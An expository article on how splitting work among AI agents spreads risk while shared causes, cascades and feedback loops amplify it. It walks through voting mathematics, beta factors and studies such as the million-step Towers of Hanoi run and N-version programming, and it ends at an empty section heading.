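# Risk in Multi-Agent AI Systems: When Dividing a Task Spreads Risk and When Feedback Loops Amplify It

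## What it means to spread or amplify risk among agents

A multi-agent AI system is a set of two or more AI agents that exchange messages or act on the same environment. An agent here is a program, usually built on a large language model (a neural network that generates text), that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Developers combine agents when a task is too big for one, when its parts can run side by side, or when the work needs checking. One agent's mistake may stay small, or another agent may catch it. But the mistake may also pass from agent to agent, with each one building on it, and do far more harm than it would have if a single agent had worked alone.

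### Agents and how they connect

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a program that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the outcome. Two agents form a system as soon as one can affect what the other does or knows. This can happen through a message or, without any direct communication, through a file that both agents read and write.

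Suppose a company wants a report every morning on customer demand for its product. One agent could do the whole job, or a lead agent could hand out questions to several research agents (recent sales, competitors' prices, the news), a writing agent could turn their findings into a draft, and a checking agent could compare the draft with the sources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a team organized in roughly this way. A lead agent plans the research, starts subagents that search in parallel, decides whether to search further, and passes everything to an agent that matches claims to their sources.

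A multi-agent system's topology is the pattern of which agents receive which other agents' output. In a chain, a researcher passes work to a writer, who passes it to a checker. If the checker also sends objections back to the researcher, the chain becomes a ring. In a star, researchers report only to a lead agent, called the hub, and in a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's notes. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), details get lost as they pass through the hub of a star, and all work halts if the hub fails. Agents that share a common store of notes can continue when one of them stops, but they can also fall into a loop in which one agent writes a finding, another writes a follow-up, the first responds, and the work never converges.

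Simple patterns are still the most common. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely built systems of explicitly connected agents, except in coding, where commercial tools already start worker agents for parallel subtasks. Customer-facing systems with several agents mostly used discrete hand-offs, often with only one agent active at a time.

### Splitting, duplicating and checking

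There are three basic ways to divide work among agents, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* has a name for each: sectioning, voting and evaluator-optimizer.

Splitting (sectioning) gives each agent a different part of the task. A failure then damages one part, and can damage others that depend on it. Splitting also creates hand-offs between agents. In one experiment reported in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), separate agents planned, implemented, tested and reviewed software, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the actual work. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and their number is the usual measure of how much computing it uses. Anthropic advises splitting a task only where each agent can do its part without the others' context.

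Duplicating a task means giving it to several agents and combining their answers. For example, several agents with differently worded prompts might review the same code for security holes. A vote can override one agent's error unless the other agents make the same error.

With a checker, one agent produces something and another evaluates it, usually sending it back with comments until it passes. This works well when the criteria are explicit, but it can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic reports that the most significant failure of checking agents is to declare success after one or two tests pass. Such a checker adds cost and creates a false sense of security.

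Most real teams of agents divide some work, check some, and duplicate some. For the morning report, agents split the research and check the draft, and a cautious company might also have two agents look up the sales figures separately.

### Two measures of risk and one baseline

Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For a system that runs every day, both the expected loss, which is the average over all days, and the chance of a very large loss matter. The average can hide the chance of a very large loss. A company that loses $50 every day and a company that loses $1,000 on one day in twenty have the same expected loss, but if losing $1,000 in a day would bankrupt either company, only the second risks bankruptcy.

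Spreading risk means dividing a task so that one failure does little damage or gets corrected, and large joint failures become rarer. Risk is amplified when interaction among the agents makes the system's expected loss larger than the initial failures alone would cause. Judging whether a team is worth using also requires a single-agent baseline, in which one agent does the same task with the same tools and amount of compute.

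Comparisons between agent teams and single agents go wrong most often on the token budget. Anthropic found that its multi-agent research system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. But on a separate test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and the company's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens. Anthropic would reply that this is the purpose of a team, which can make good use of more tokens than fit into one agent's working context.

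Studies that give single agents and teams equal budgets disagree about which performs better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat teams from three model families on questions that require several linked steps. *EvoMAS* (2026), which uses an evolutionary search to design teams, reports that its teams led by 7.7 percentage points at a matched budget on a benchmark of real software bugs. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) probably has the strictest accounting, since it counts every token a team's agents generate, including hidden reasoning, and ends the attempt when the budget runs out. All of these studies measure how often the task succeeds. A full comparison of risk would also measure how much harm the failures cause and how bad the worst ones are.

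### Ten agents that each fail on one day in twenty

Suppose ten agents each write a tenth of the morning report, each agent fails on 5% of days, and each failed part costs $100.

If the failures are independent, an average of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 agents fail per day. No agent fails on about 60% of days, exactly one fails on about 32%, and three or more fail on about 1%. The probability that all ten fail on the same day is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

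Suppose instead that the agents make no errors of their own but all take their figures from one database, which is wrong on 5% of days. Each agent's part is still wrong on 5% of days, so the report still averages 0.5 wrong parts a day. But now all ten parts are wrong on the same days, and the report is perfect on the rest. The expected loss is $50 a day in both cases. The team of independent agents almost never loses $1,000 in a day, while the team that shares a database does so about once every three weeks.

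In a common-cause failure, several agents fail together because they share a model, prompt, source or tool, without influencing one another. The term comes from reliability engineering. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines such events as multiple component failures from shared root causes. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also counts hidden deficiencies that would have made the components fail if the plant had needed them. That wider definition suits agents because ten copies of one model have the same blind spots even when nothing exposes them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of five fraud-detection agents adapted from the same base model. Fraudsters find a pattern that the model misclassifies, all five agents let it through, and the system reports high confidence because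 they agree.

A single agent that writes the whole report and fails on 5% of days also loses $1,000 on one day in twenty, just like the team with the faulty database. Splitting the work among ten agents with one shared weakness therefore gains nothing here. The independent team spreads the risk. Its expected loss is the same, but it almost never loses $1,000 in a day.

It does rest on the assumption that a failed part costs only itself. If one wrong part makes the whole report useless, the independent team loses $1,000 on every day when anyone fails, which is 40% of days, and its expected loss rises to about $400. The single agent and the team with the faulty database stay at $50. For a task like that, independence without correction is the worst arrangement of the three. (An agent with a tenth of the work might also fail less often than one with all of it, which would help the team.)

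### Errors that travel and errors that return

So far, no agent in the example has influenced another. The simplest kind of influence is error carry-through, in which an error passes down a one-way sequence of agents. In another hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The wrong number stays the same, but each step commits more money to it, so carry-through can amplify a loss. The length of the chain limits this amplification because the error never returns to an earlier agent.

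Chains can also introduce errors. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how well the model could answer factual questions from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models would presumably lose less, but the experiment shows how small losses add up when no step includes a check against the original.

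A feedback loop is a path by which an agent's output affects its own later input, through messages or through the environment. In the morning report example, a loop forms if the writing agent uses yesterday's report as background. Another loop, harder to spot, forms if shops order stock because of the report and their orders appear in the next day's data as demand. The best-known example of a feedback loop is the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another's trades. Hammond and colleagues point out that a loop can either amplify or dampen what passes through it.

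Loop gain is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance. Suppose the writing agent overstates demand by 100 units every day, plus half of the previous day's excess. The overstatement is 100 units on the first day, then 150, then 175, and it approaches 200. The gain is 0.5, and the feedback is positive because the returning error pushes in the same direction as the original one.

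Replace the carry-over with a checking agent that compares yesterday's figure with actual sales and has the writer lower today's figure by half of yesterday's excess. The overstatement now runs 100, 50, 75, 62.5 and settles at about 67. The gain is −0.5, and the feedback is negative, or damping. One formula covers both cases. With a standing error *d* and a gain *g*, the overstatement settles at

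*d* / (1 − *g*).

The positive loop doubles the error and the negative loop removes a third of it. "Positive" and "negative" describe the direction in which a loop pushes the error, not whether the loop is good or bad, and here the negative loop makes the team safer. But a negative loop can overcorrect. If a checker subtracted one and a half times the previous day's excess, the error would swing back and forth by larger amounts each day, because a disturbance dies out only if the absolute value of the gain is below one. A checking loop can also stall if the writer cannot act on the checker's objection, since the draft then goes back and forth without improving. For this reason, Anthropic recommends a maximum number of rounds and a fallback such as asking a human.

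The same arithmetic applies to the number of failures. Go back to the ten agents and their 0.5 independent failures a day, and suppose that each failure triggers *g* further failures on average, each of those triggers *g* more, and so on. The expected total is

0.5 + 0.5*g* + 0.5*g*² + … = 0.5 / (1 − *g*).

With *g* = 0.5 the total is 1, twice the initial number, and with *g* = 0.9 it is 5. The formula assumes an unlimited number of agents. With only ten, the total would be lower, because an agent that has already failed cannot fail again that day. A series of failures triggered in this way is called a cascade. A cascade can happen without a closed loop, because each failure may bring down agents that had no part in the earlier ones, but a loop lets it continue after a one-way chain would have run out of agents.

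Triggered failures therefore raise the average, whereas the faulty database left it at 0.5 and only made the failures happen together. *HARP* (2026), a framework for measuring how harm spreads through teams of agents, measures the increase by dividing the harm across the whole system by the harm at the component where the researchers introduced the fault. If every failure does the same harm, this ratio would be 2 for *g* = 0.5. The ratio covers only what happens after a fault, so a team with a high ratio but very rare faults could still cause less harm overall than a single agent that fails often.

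A common cause and a cascade can be hard to tell apart from the outside. If ten agents agree on a wrong answer, they may share a flaw, or nine of them may have followed the tenth. One way to find out is to cut the connection between them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, did this with large populations of language-model agents that recommended unfamiliar songs. Only some agents could see how often others had already recommended each song. Where the counts were visible, recommendations snowballed, became unpredictable and drifted away from the songs' intrinsic appeal. Any taste the agents shared would have shown up in both conditions, so the snowballing has to come from influence. The agents were generally far more prone to herding than people, and their cascades were less able to self-correct.

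### Dividing the responsibility

Spreading risk can also mean agreeing to share losses, as with insurance. If ten companies each own one of the agents and split every $1,000 loss equally, each pays $100, but the losses are as large and as frequent as before. They may become more frequent, because each owner has less reason to prevent them. Hammond and colleagues compare this effect to bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help, and add that it can be unclear who, if anyone, is legally liable for harm that several agents caused together. Reid and colleagues argue that every agent therefore needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions and for the limits on them.

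## How independent errors can be contained

The ten agents that split the morning report did badly when one wrong part ruined the whole, because no agent corrected another. With correction, a team can in theory become far more reliable than any of its members. The argument has four premises:

- The agents err independently of one another.
- When several agents err on the same step, they give different wrong answers, so the errors do not add up to a majority.
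- Something can check each step before the next one builds on it.
- The rule that combines the answers picks the right one when it is there.

### Long chains and majority votes

Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of which must be right, and an agent that has made no mistake so far gets the next step right with probability *p*. It completes the task with probability

*p*ⁿ.

With a 1% chance of error per step, that is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000 steps.

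The formula overstates a single agent's reliability, because *p* tends to fall as the agent's context fills up with its own earlier work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. With the paper's assumed numbers, the agent's error rate rises from about 1% when it is fresh to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. This is a reason to divide long tasks even if nobody checks the work.

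The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved a theorem about juries in 1785. If *N* voters (an odd number) choose between two options, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *N*/2,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *N*. For three voters this is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If *p* is above one half, the probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

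To see why, we can add two voters to the group. They can change the outcome only if a single voter decided the earlier vote. They overturn a wrong majority if that voter was wrong and both newcomers are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². They overturn a right majority if that voter was right and both newcomers are wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The first case is more likely exactly when *p* is above one half.

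The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) rejects as untenable the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, since real voters share evidence and therefore errors. In one respect, though, the theorem understates how well voting can work for agents, because it assumes only two options, so all wrong votes go to the same answer. An agent that writes a number or a paragraph can be wrong in many ways, and if the wrong answers differ enough from each other, the right one can win with less than half the votes.

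### Where the vote takes place

If a task has 100 steps and an agent has a 1% chance of error at each, the agent completes the task about 37% of the time. Suppose instead that three agents with independent errors do every step, and all three start the next step from the majority answer. A step then goes wrong only if at least two agents fail on it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The whole task succeeds about 97% of the time.

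The three agents could instead each do the whole task alone and vote once at the end, which takes the same 300 agent-steps. But each complete run is right only 36.6% of the time. If the wrong runs agree with each other, the majority is right with probability 0.366³ + 3 × 0.366² × 0.634, or about 30%, which is worse than a single agent. Five runs would do worse still, at 26%, because by Condorcet's theorem, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time.

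| When three agents vote | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| After every step | 97% |
| After every 10 steps | 77% |
| After every 25 steps | 58% |
| Once, at the end | 30% |

The table assumes that wrong answers always match. If they never matched, and the system picked at random when all three runs differed, the final vote would succeed about 45% of the time. A checker that always identified a correct result when at least one of the three runs produced it would raise this to 75%, still far below 97%.

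When agents vote only at the end, a single error makes an agent's whole run count as wrong. If three agents work through the same task and one errs at step 12, another at step 47 and the third at step 80, all three complete runs are wrong, and the final vote has no correct run to select. If they vote after every step, the two correct agents outvote the one that erred each time, and the result is correct. When the agents vote therefore matters at least as much as how many take part.

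### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to an extremely long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution could handle five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

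Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. No call saw any earlier moves, so they could not confuse the model.

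For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one of them led every other by *k* votes. This is a version of the gambler's ruin, an old problem about a gambler who bets one coin at a time and stops when he is *k* coins up or *k* coins down. Assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Any series of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k* has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, that ends with the wrong answer ahead by *k*. The mirror image contains *k* more wrong votes and *k* fewer right ones, so its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with probability

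1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

and a task of *s* steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power *s*.

If a model errs once in 1,000 moves, it has almost no chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without voting. With a required lead of two votes, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three, it is 99.9%. Adding one vote to the required lead allows the model to complete a task about a thousand times longer with the same reliability, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, *s*. The total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*.

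The rule also needs few calls on short tasks. In the 100-step example, requiring a lead of two would succeed 99% of the time with just over two calls per step on average, because the system makes a third call only when the first two answers differ.

The steps have to be small for this to work. If each agent made ten moves at a time, two agents would agree only if all ten moves matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

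The system also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, even where a program could have repaired the format. Roughly one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, but about one in ten was wrong among those longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did affect how often errors coincided. With a long token limit and a program that repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on clearly more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors.

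The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly with a required lead of three, which meant more than three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues had first tested whether errors were independent by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move was wrong both times.

One move did need 18 rounds of voting. In the published sample answers for that move, the model sometimes misread which end of a list was the top of a peg. Two wrong answers competed with the right one, and both contained the same illegal move. They counted as different answers only because the model wrote the resulting position differently in each. If the system had compared moves alone, it would have counted those wrong votes together.

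Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They wanted to know whether language models can carry out a very long plan without making a mistake, and for this puzzle the models clearly can. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents the result as matching its own theory of agents that cross-check one another, although that theory covers missing messages, not confidently wrong ones.

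### What the puzzle supplied in advance

The puzzle was a favourable case because every prompt contained a correct strategy, a few lists of numbers described the position completely, and nearly all moves were about equally easy.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) kept the supplied strategy but chose a puzzle with harder moves. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers on each side, this takes only 195 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of OpenAI's o4-mini and required a lead of three votes, as in the million-step experiment. The system solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

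Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually because it miscounted a long row of identical checkers. Voting makes an error on such moves more likely. Suppose the model never errs on 194 moves, but on one other move it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The average error rate is only 0.3%, and if the errors were spread evenly across the moves, requiring a lead of three votes would solve the puzzle practically every time. With all the errors on one move, a lead of three gets that move right only 23% of the time, and a lead of ten less than 2%.

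Pushkin and Abbé found that giving each call a little more to do was a partial remedy, because the smallest possible step is not always the safest. When the votes on a move disagreed, their system had calls predict eight moves ahead, some starting from the current position and some from the one before, and pooled their predictions for the disputed move. This raised success with 13 checkers from 0 to 76% but used nearly five times as many tokens. Starting earlier can make a hard move easier to predict. On the hardest move in a 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when a call began at that move, 74% when it began one move earlier, and 100% when it began two moves earlier.

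Hand-offs are another reason to avoid very small steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, an agent can pass on everything that matters in one line, but in most work it has to write a summary, which loses some information. Anchan and Sen include this loss in their model. In their ledger example, each hand-off multiplies the chance of success by about 0.98. Over 100 transactions, their illustrative numbers imply that a single agent would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts, a hundred agents with one transaction each about 5% of the time, and twenty agents with five each about 16% of the time.

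They also tested the model on a real ledger task. They predicted that a series of five-step agents would overtake a single agent at about 10 steps, using runs that measured only the single agent's decline and the loss per hand-off. The series did outperform the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they did not test the predicted crossover point.

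A ledger, like the puzzles, is already divided into steps. There is less evidence on tasks that agents must divide themselves, and it is more mixed. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt with multiplying large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated the process on the parts. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but schools teach a standard way to break down multiplication, which must have appeared many times in the model's training data.

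A less encouraging comparison, by Jwalapuram and colleagues and cited by Anchan and Sen, covered six frameworks that design a team of agents automatically. Sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer beat them in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on one task with a lot of context, where the automatic frameworks failed, an expert's way of dividing the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Newer models are probably better at finding such divisions, though neither result shows how much better.

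Voting on each step cannot fix a task that was badly divided. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists wrong decomposition as a separate type of failure, in which an agent understands the goal but leaves out a necessary step or puts the steps in the wrong order. The task can then fail even if every step wins its vote unanimously. This is a risk for systems such as *OneDayAgent* (2026), which splits everyday requests into subtasks without human help. It keeps the original request as the goal that every subtask must serve, which may catch some bad plans.

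Some tasks may not need a team. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Agentless, a fixed workflow for repairing software, alongside the million-step result as a case where simpler control can be preferable. Single models have improved even on the original puzzle. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini alone solved 73% of a set of Towers of Hanoi problems, and a system of planning agents raised this to 91%. Six disks are evidently no longer the limit for one model, but a run of a million moves would still almost certainly fail without correction, even at an error rate of one in 100,000 moves.

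### Why new random seeds do not make errors independent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make a much broader claim than Meyerson and colleagues. They report that voting brought three kinds of business task, among them invoice checking and contract analysis, down to 3.4 errors per million actions. This is the target of Six Sigma, a method of quality control from manufacturing. Their system splits a task into small actions, has five agents do each one, and adds agents, up to thirteen, when the vote is close. It groups answers by similarity of meaning and picks one from the largest group. (This is a looser rule than an exact match, and two invoice totals that differ in one digit might land in the same group.)

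If each agent errs on 5% of actions, independently of the others, Condorcet's formula gives a majority vote an error rate of about 0.12% with five agents and about one per million with thirteen. Patel and colleagues give 3.4 per million for thirteen agents, which seems to be a miscalculation, but either rate would be very low.

Both depend on independence, which Patel and colleagues justify by pointing to different random seeds and the randomness of sampling. A seed is the number that starts the random draws a model uses to choose its words. A new seed produces another draw from the same probabilities, like rolling the same loaded die again. If a model misreads a certain contract clause 70% of the time, thirteen seeds will produce about nine misreadings, and the vote will select the wrong reading. The draws are independent for that one clause, but across many clauses the errors cluster on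 those that are hard for the model, which makes this a common-cause failure.

Patel and colleagues' own figures show the problem. They report a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of their agents, which fell to 0.18 with more random sampling and to about 0.08 with models from different companies. They also derive a limit for correlated errors. If *q* is one agent's error rate, *Q* the team's error rate under independence and *ρ* the correlation, the team's error rate is at most

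(1 − *ρ*)*Q* + *ρq*.

With *ρ* = 0.08 and *q* = 0.05, this limit is about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the reported rate. The true rate could be lower, but adding agents reduces only *Q*, so it cannot bring the limit below *ρq*. Guaranteeing 3.4 errors per million with thirteen agents would require a correlation below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues state that their design tolerates a correlation of 0.99, apparently because they rearranged the formula incorrectly.

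The figure of 3.4 errors per million actions appears to be a calculation rather than a count of actual errors. According to an appendix, the error rates follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes that errors are independent. At that rate, someone would have to grade about 300,000 actions to expect to find one error.

The share of close votes does look like an observation. About 11% of actions led to a contested vote, such as three against two. If five agents each erred independently on 5% of actions, only about 2% of actions should lead to such a vote. The agents may have erred more often than 5%, or their errors may have been concentrated on the hard actions. In some cases, such as the routing of ambiguous customer complaints, there may have been no single right answer. Any of these would invalidate the calculation.

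## Why several agents can fail together

Agents can fail together without a feedback loop or any messages between them, as the ten report writers did when they all used the same faulty database. A question that misleads every agent can have the same effect. Voting then helps little, because most of the agents make the same error.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe common-cause failure with one number, the beta factor (*β*). It is the share of an agent's failures that come from a cause common to all the agents. If each agent fails with probability *q*, the common cause strikes with probability *βq* and makes every agent fail at once. When it does not strike, each agent fails independently with probability

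*r* = (*q* − *βq*) / (1 − *βq*).

A majority vote among three agents then fails with probability

*βq* + (1 − *βq*)(3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³).

Suppose each agent fails on 5% of tasks and one fifth of those failures are shared. Then the common cause occurs on 1% of tasks, *r* is about 4%, and the vote fails on about 1.5% of tasks. If all failures were independent, the vote would fail on 0.7% of tasks.

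| Agents voting | Failure rate if all errors are independent | Failure rate if one fifth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 1.00% |

As with the limit that Patel and colleagues derived, adding agents reduces only the independent part of the failure rate, so the rate never falls below 1%.

### Three agents reading chemical hazard pages

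In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the beta factor to a real system. The system finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency website, captures it as images, and has an agent read off the hazard statements. The researchers replaced this agent with three, built on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model of the kind companies run on their own machines. A program kept every statement that at least two agents reported.

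Each of the three agents read the saved pages for nine substances, ten times per page. Three runs failed because of server errors, which left 267. No agent made a mistake on the two pages that listed a single hazard statement. On the seven pages with several statements, GPT-5-mini made a mistake in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69, and Qwen in 30 of 70.

From these counts, Tunctürk and colleagues calculated the chance of reading ten pages in a row correctly, assuming that four in five pages list several statements. For GPT-5-mini alone, the chance is between 69% and 99.5%. The vote's chance is 53% to 70% when calculated from the agents' separate results, and 60% to 89% when fitted to the actual votes. The vote was much better than Qwen alone, which had a chance of about 1%. But there is no sign that the vote beat the best agent, which makes sense because two weaker agents can outvote one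 that is nearly always right.

The program that combines the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability *v*, and the agents' vote goes wrong with probability *Φ*, the system fails with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*)*Φ*.

Adding agents does not reduce *v*. According to Tunctürk and colleagues, a voter that failed on 5% of pages would raise the system's failure rate to between 8% and 11%, hardly better than Gemini alone. The one wrong result in the experiment came from the combining rule. After a server error removed Gemini's answer, the rule required the other two agents to agree, but one of them had left out a statement.

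The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, they should have failed together about three times, but they never did. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and all of Qwen's were on three others. If Gemini's substance had been one of Qwen's three, the vote would have failed seven more times. With seven substances, the chance of avoiding this overlap by luck is 4 in 7, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether the agents' errors are independent. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, they could no longer distinguish the vote's performance from the best agent's.

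Raising the beta factor from 0 to 1 also moved the upper end of the system's calculated failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%, because they had defined the shared part as a fraction of the best agent's failures, which were very rare. This definition leaves out any cause that affects only the two weaker agents, even though two failures are enough to lose a vote among three.

### Giving every agent the same false input

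Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much worse a shared error is than an error in one agent's input. They built six kinds of team: a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a mesh, and a team with several rounds of feedback. Each ran on three Qwen models and answered questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers planted a factual error either in the material all the agents shared or in the input of just one.

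When the error was in the shared material, average accuracy across the six teams fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. In the second case, the other agents still had the correct text, so the error could reach them only through that agent's messages.

The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every team, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when all agents received the error. The size of the drop also depended on the type of team. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the team with feedback rounds.

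Yu and colleagues also developed a method, REPA, that uses measurements of individual agents to predict how strongly a team will react to an error. They run each question twice, with and without the planted error. Another language model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed on four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and irrelevance to the task. REPA then fits two matrices for each agent. The first estimates how changes in the source and in other agents' messages affect the agent's input, and the second estimates how changes in its input affect its output.

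With only one kind of error, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose a planted error changes a researcher's notes by 0.6, and the writing agent passes on half of any change in the notes. That path contributes 0.3 to the change in the draft. If the writer also reads the faulty source directly, and this contributes another 0.2, the predicted change is 0.5. REPA multiplies along each path and adds up the paths. In matrix form, the predicted changes in all the agents' outputs are

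(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ) *MBz*.

Here *z* is the original change, *B* describes how it enters the agents' inputs, *M* turns changed inputs into changed outputs, and *W* carries a change from one agent's output to the next agent's. Each power of *W* adds one step, up to *L*, the number of steps in the longest path. REPA treats every round of feedback as a new set of agents, so the sum always ends.

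REPA ranked the reactions to planted errors well. Across the different teams and errors, the rank correlation between predicted and measured reactions was 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a regression that went straight from the original error to the final output and ignored the agents in between. REPA was barely better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. It also predicts only how much the text changes, not how often the answer is wrong.

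A ranking is still enough to show which agent to repair. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's role in each of several teams, which reduced accuracy to about 17%. They then used a related diagnostic to choose one agent and restored its original prompt. Accuracy rose to about 31%, close to the intact teams' 32%.

### Programs written separately

Agents with no common source can still make the same mistake, because some problems mislead people and programs in predictable ways. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, which predates language models. Several teams write the same program separately, and the finished programs vote on each result. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently.

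*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, each working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

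The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all the others were right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them, so the students' courses were not the main explanation. One shared fault was in deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

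Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concluded only that voting may still help, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent tools with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that runs through all three, but a much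 smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, so some of this gain is less impressive than it looks. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

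The number of remaining failures is almost exactly what we would expect if 18 of the 48 programs had failed on the same 419 inputs. At least two of those 18 would be in 31% of the groups of three, and 31% of 419 is about 131. This would be a milder common cause than the one in the beta-factor model, because the other 30 programs would get those inputs right and a large enough group could outvote the mistake. But enlarging the groups would reduce failures slowly, since 27% of groups of five would still have a majority that makes the mistake.

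### How often different models make the same mistake

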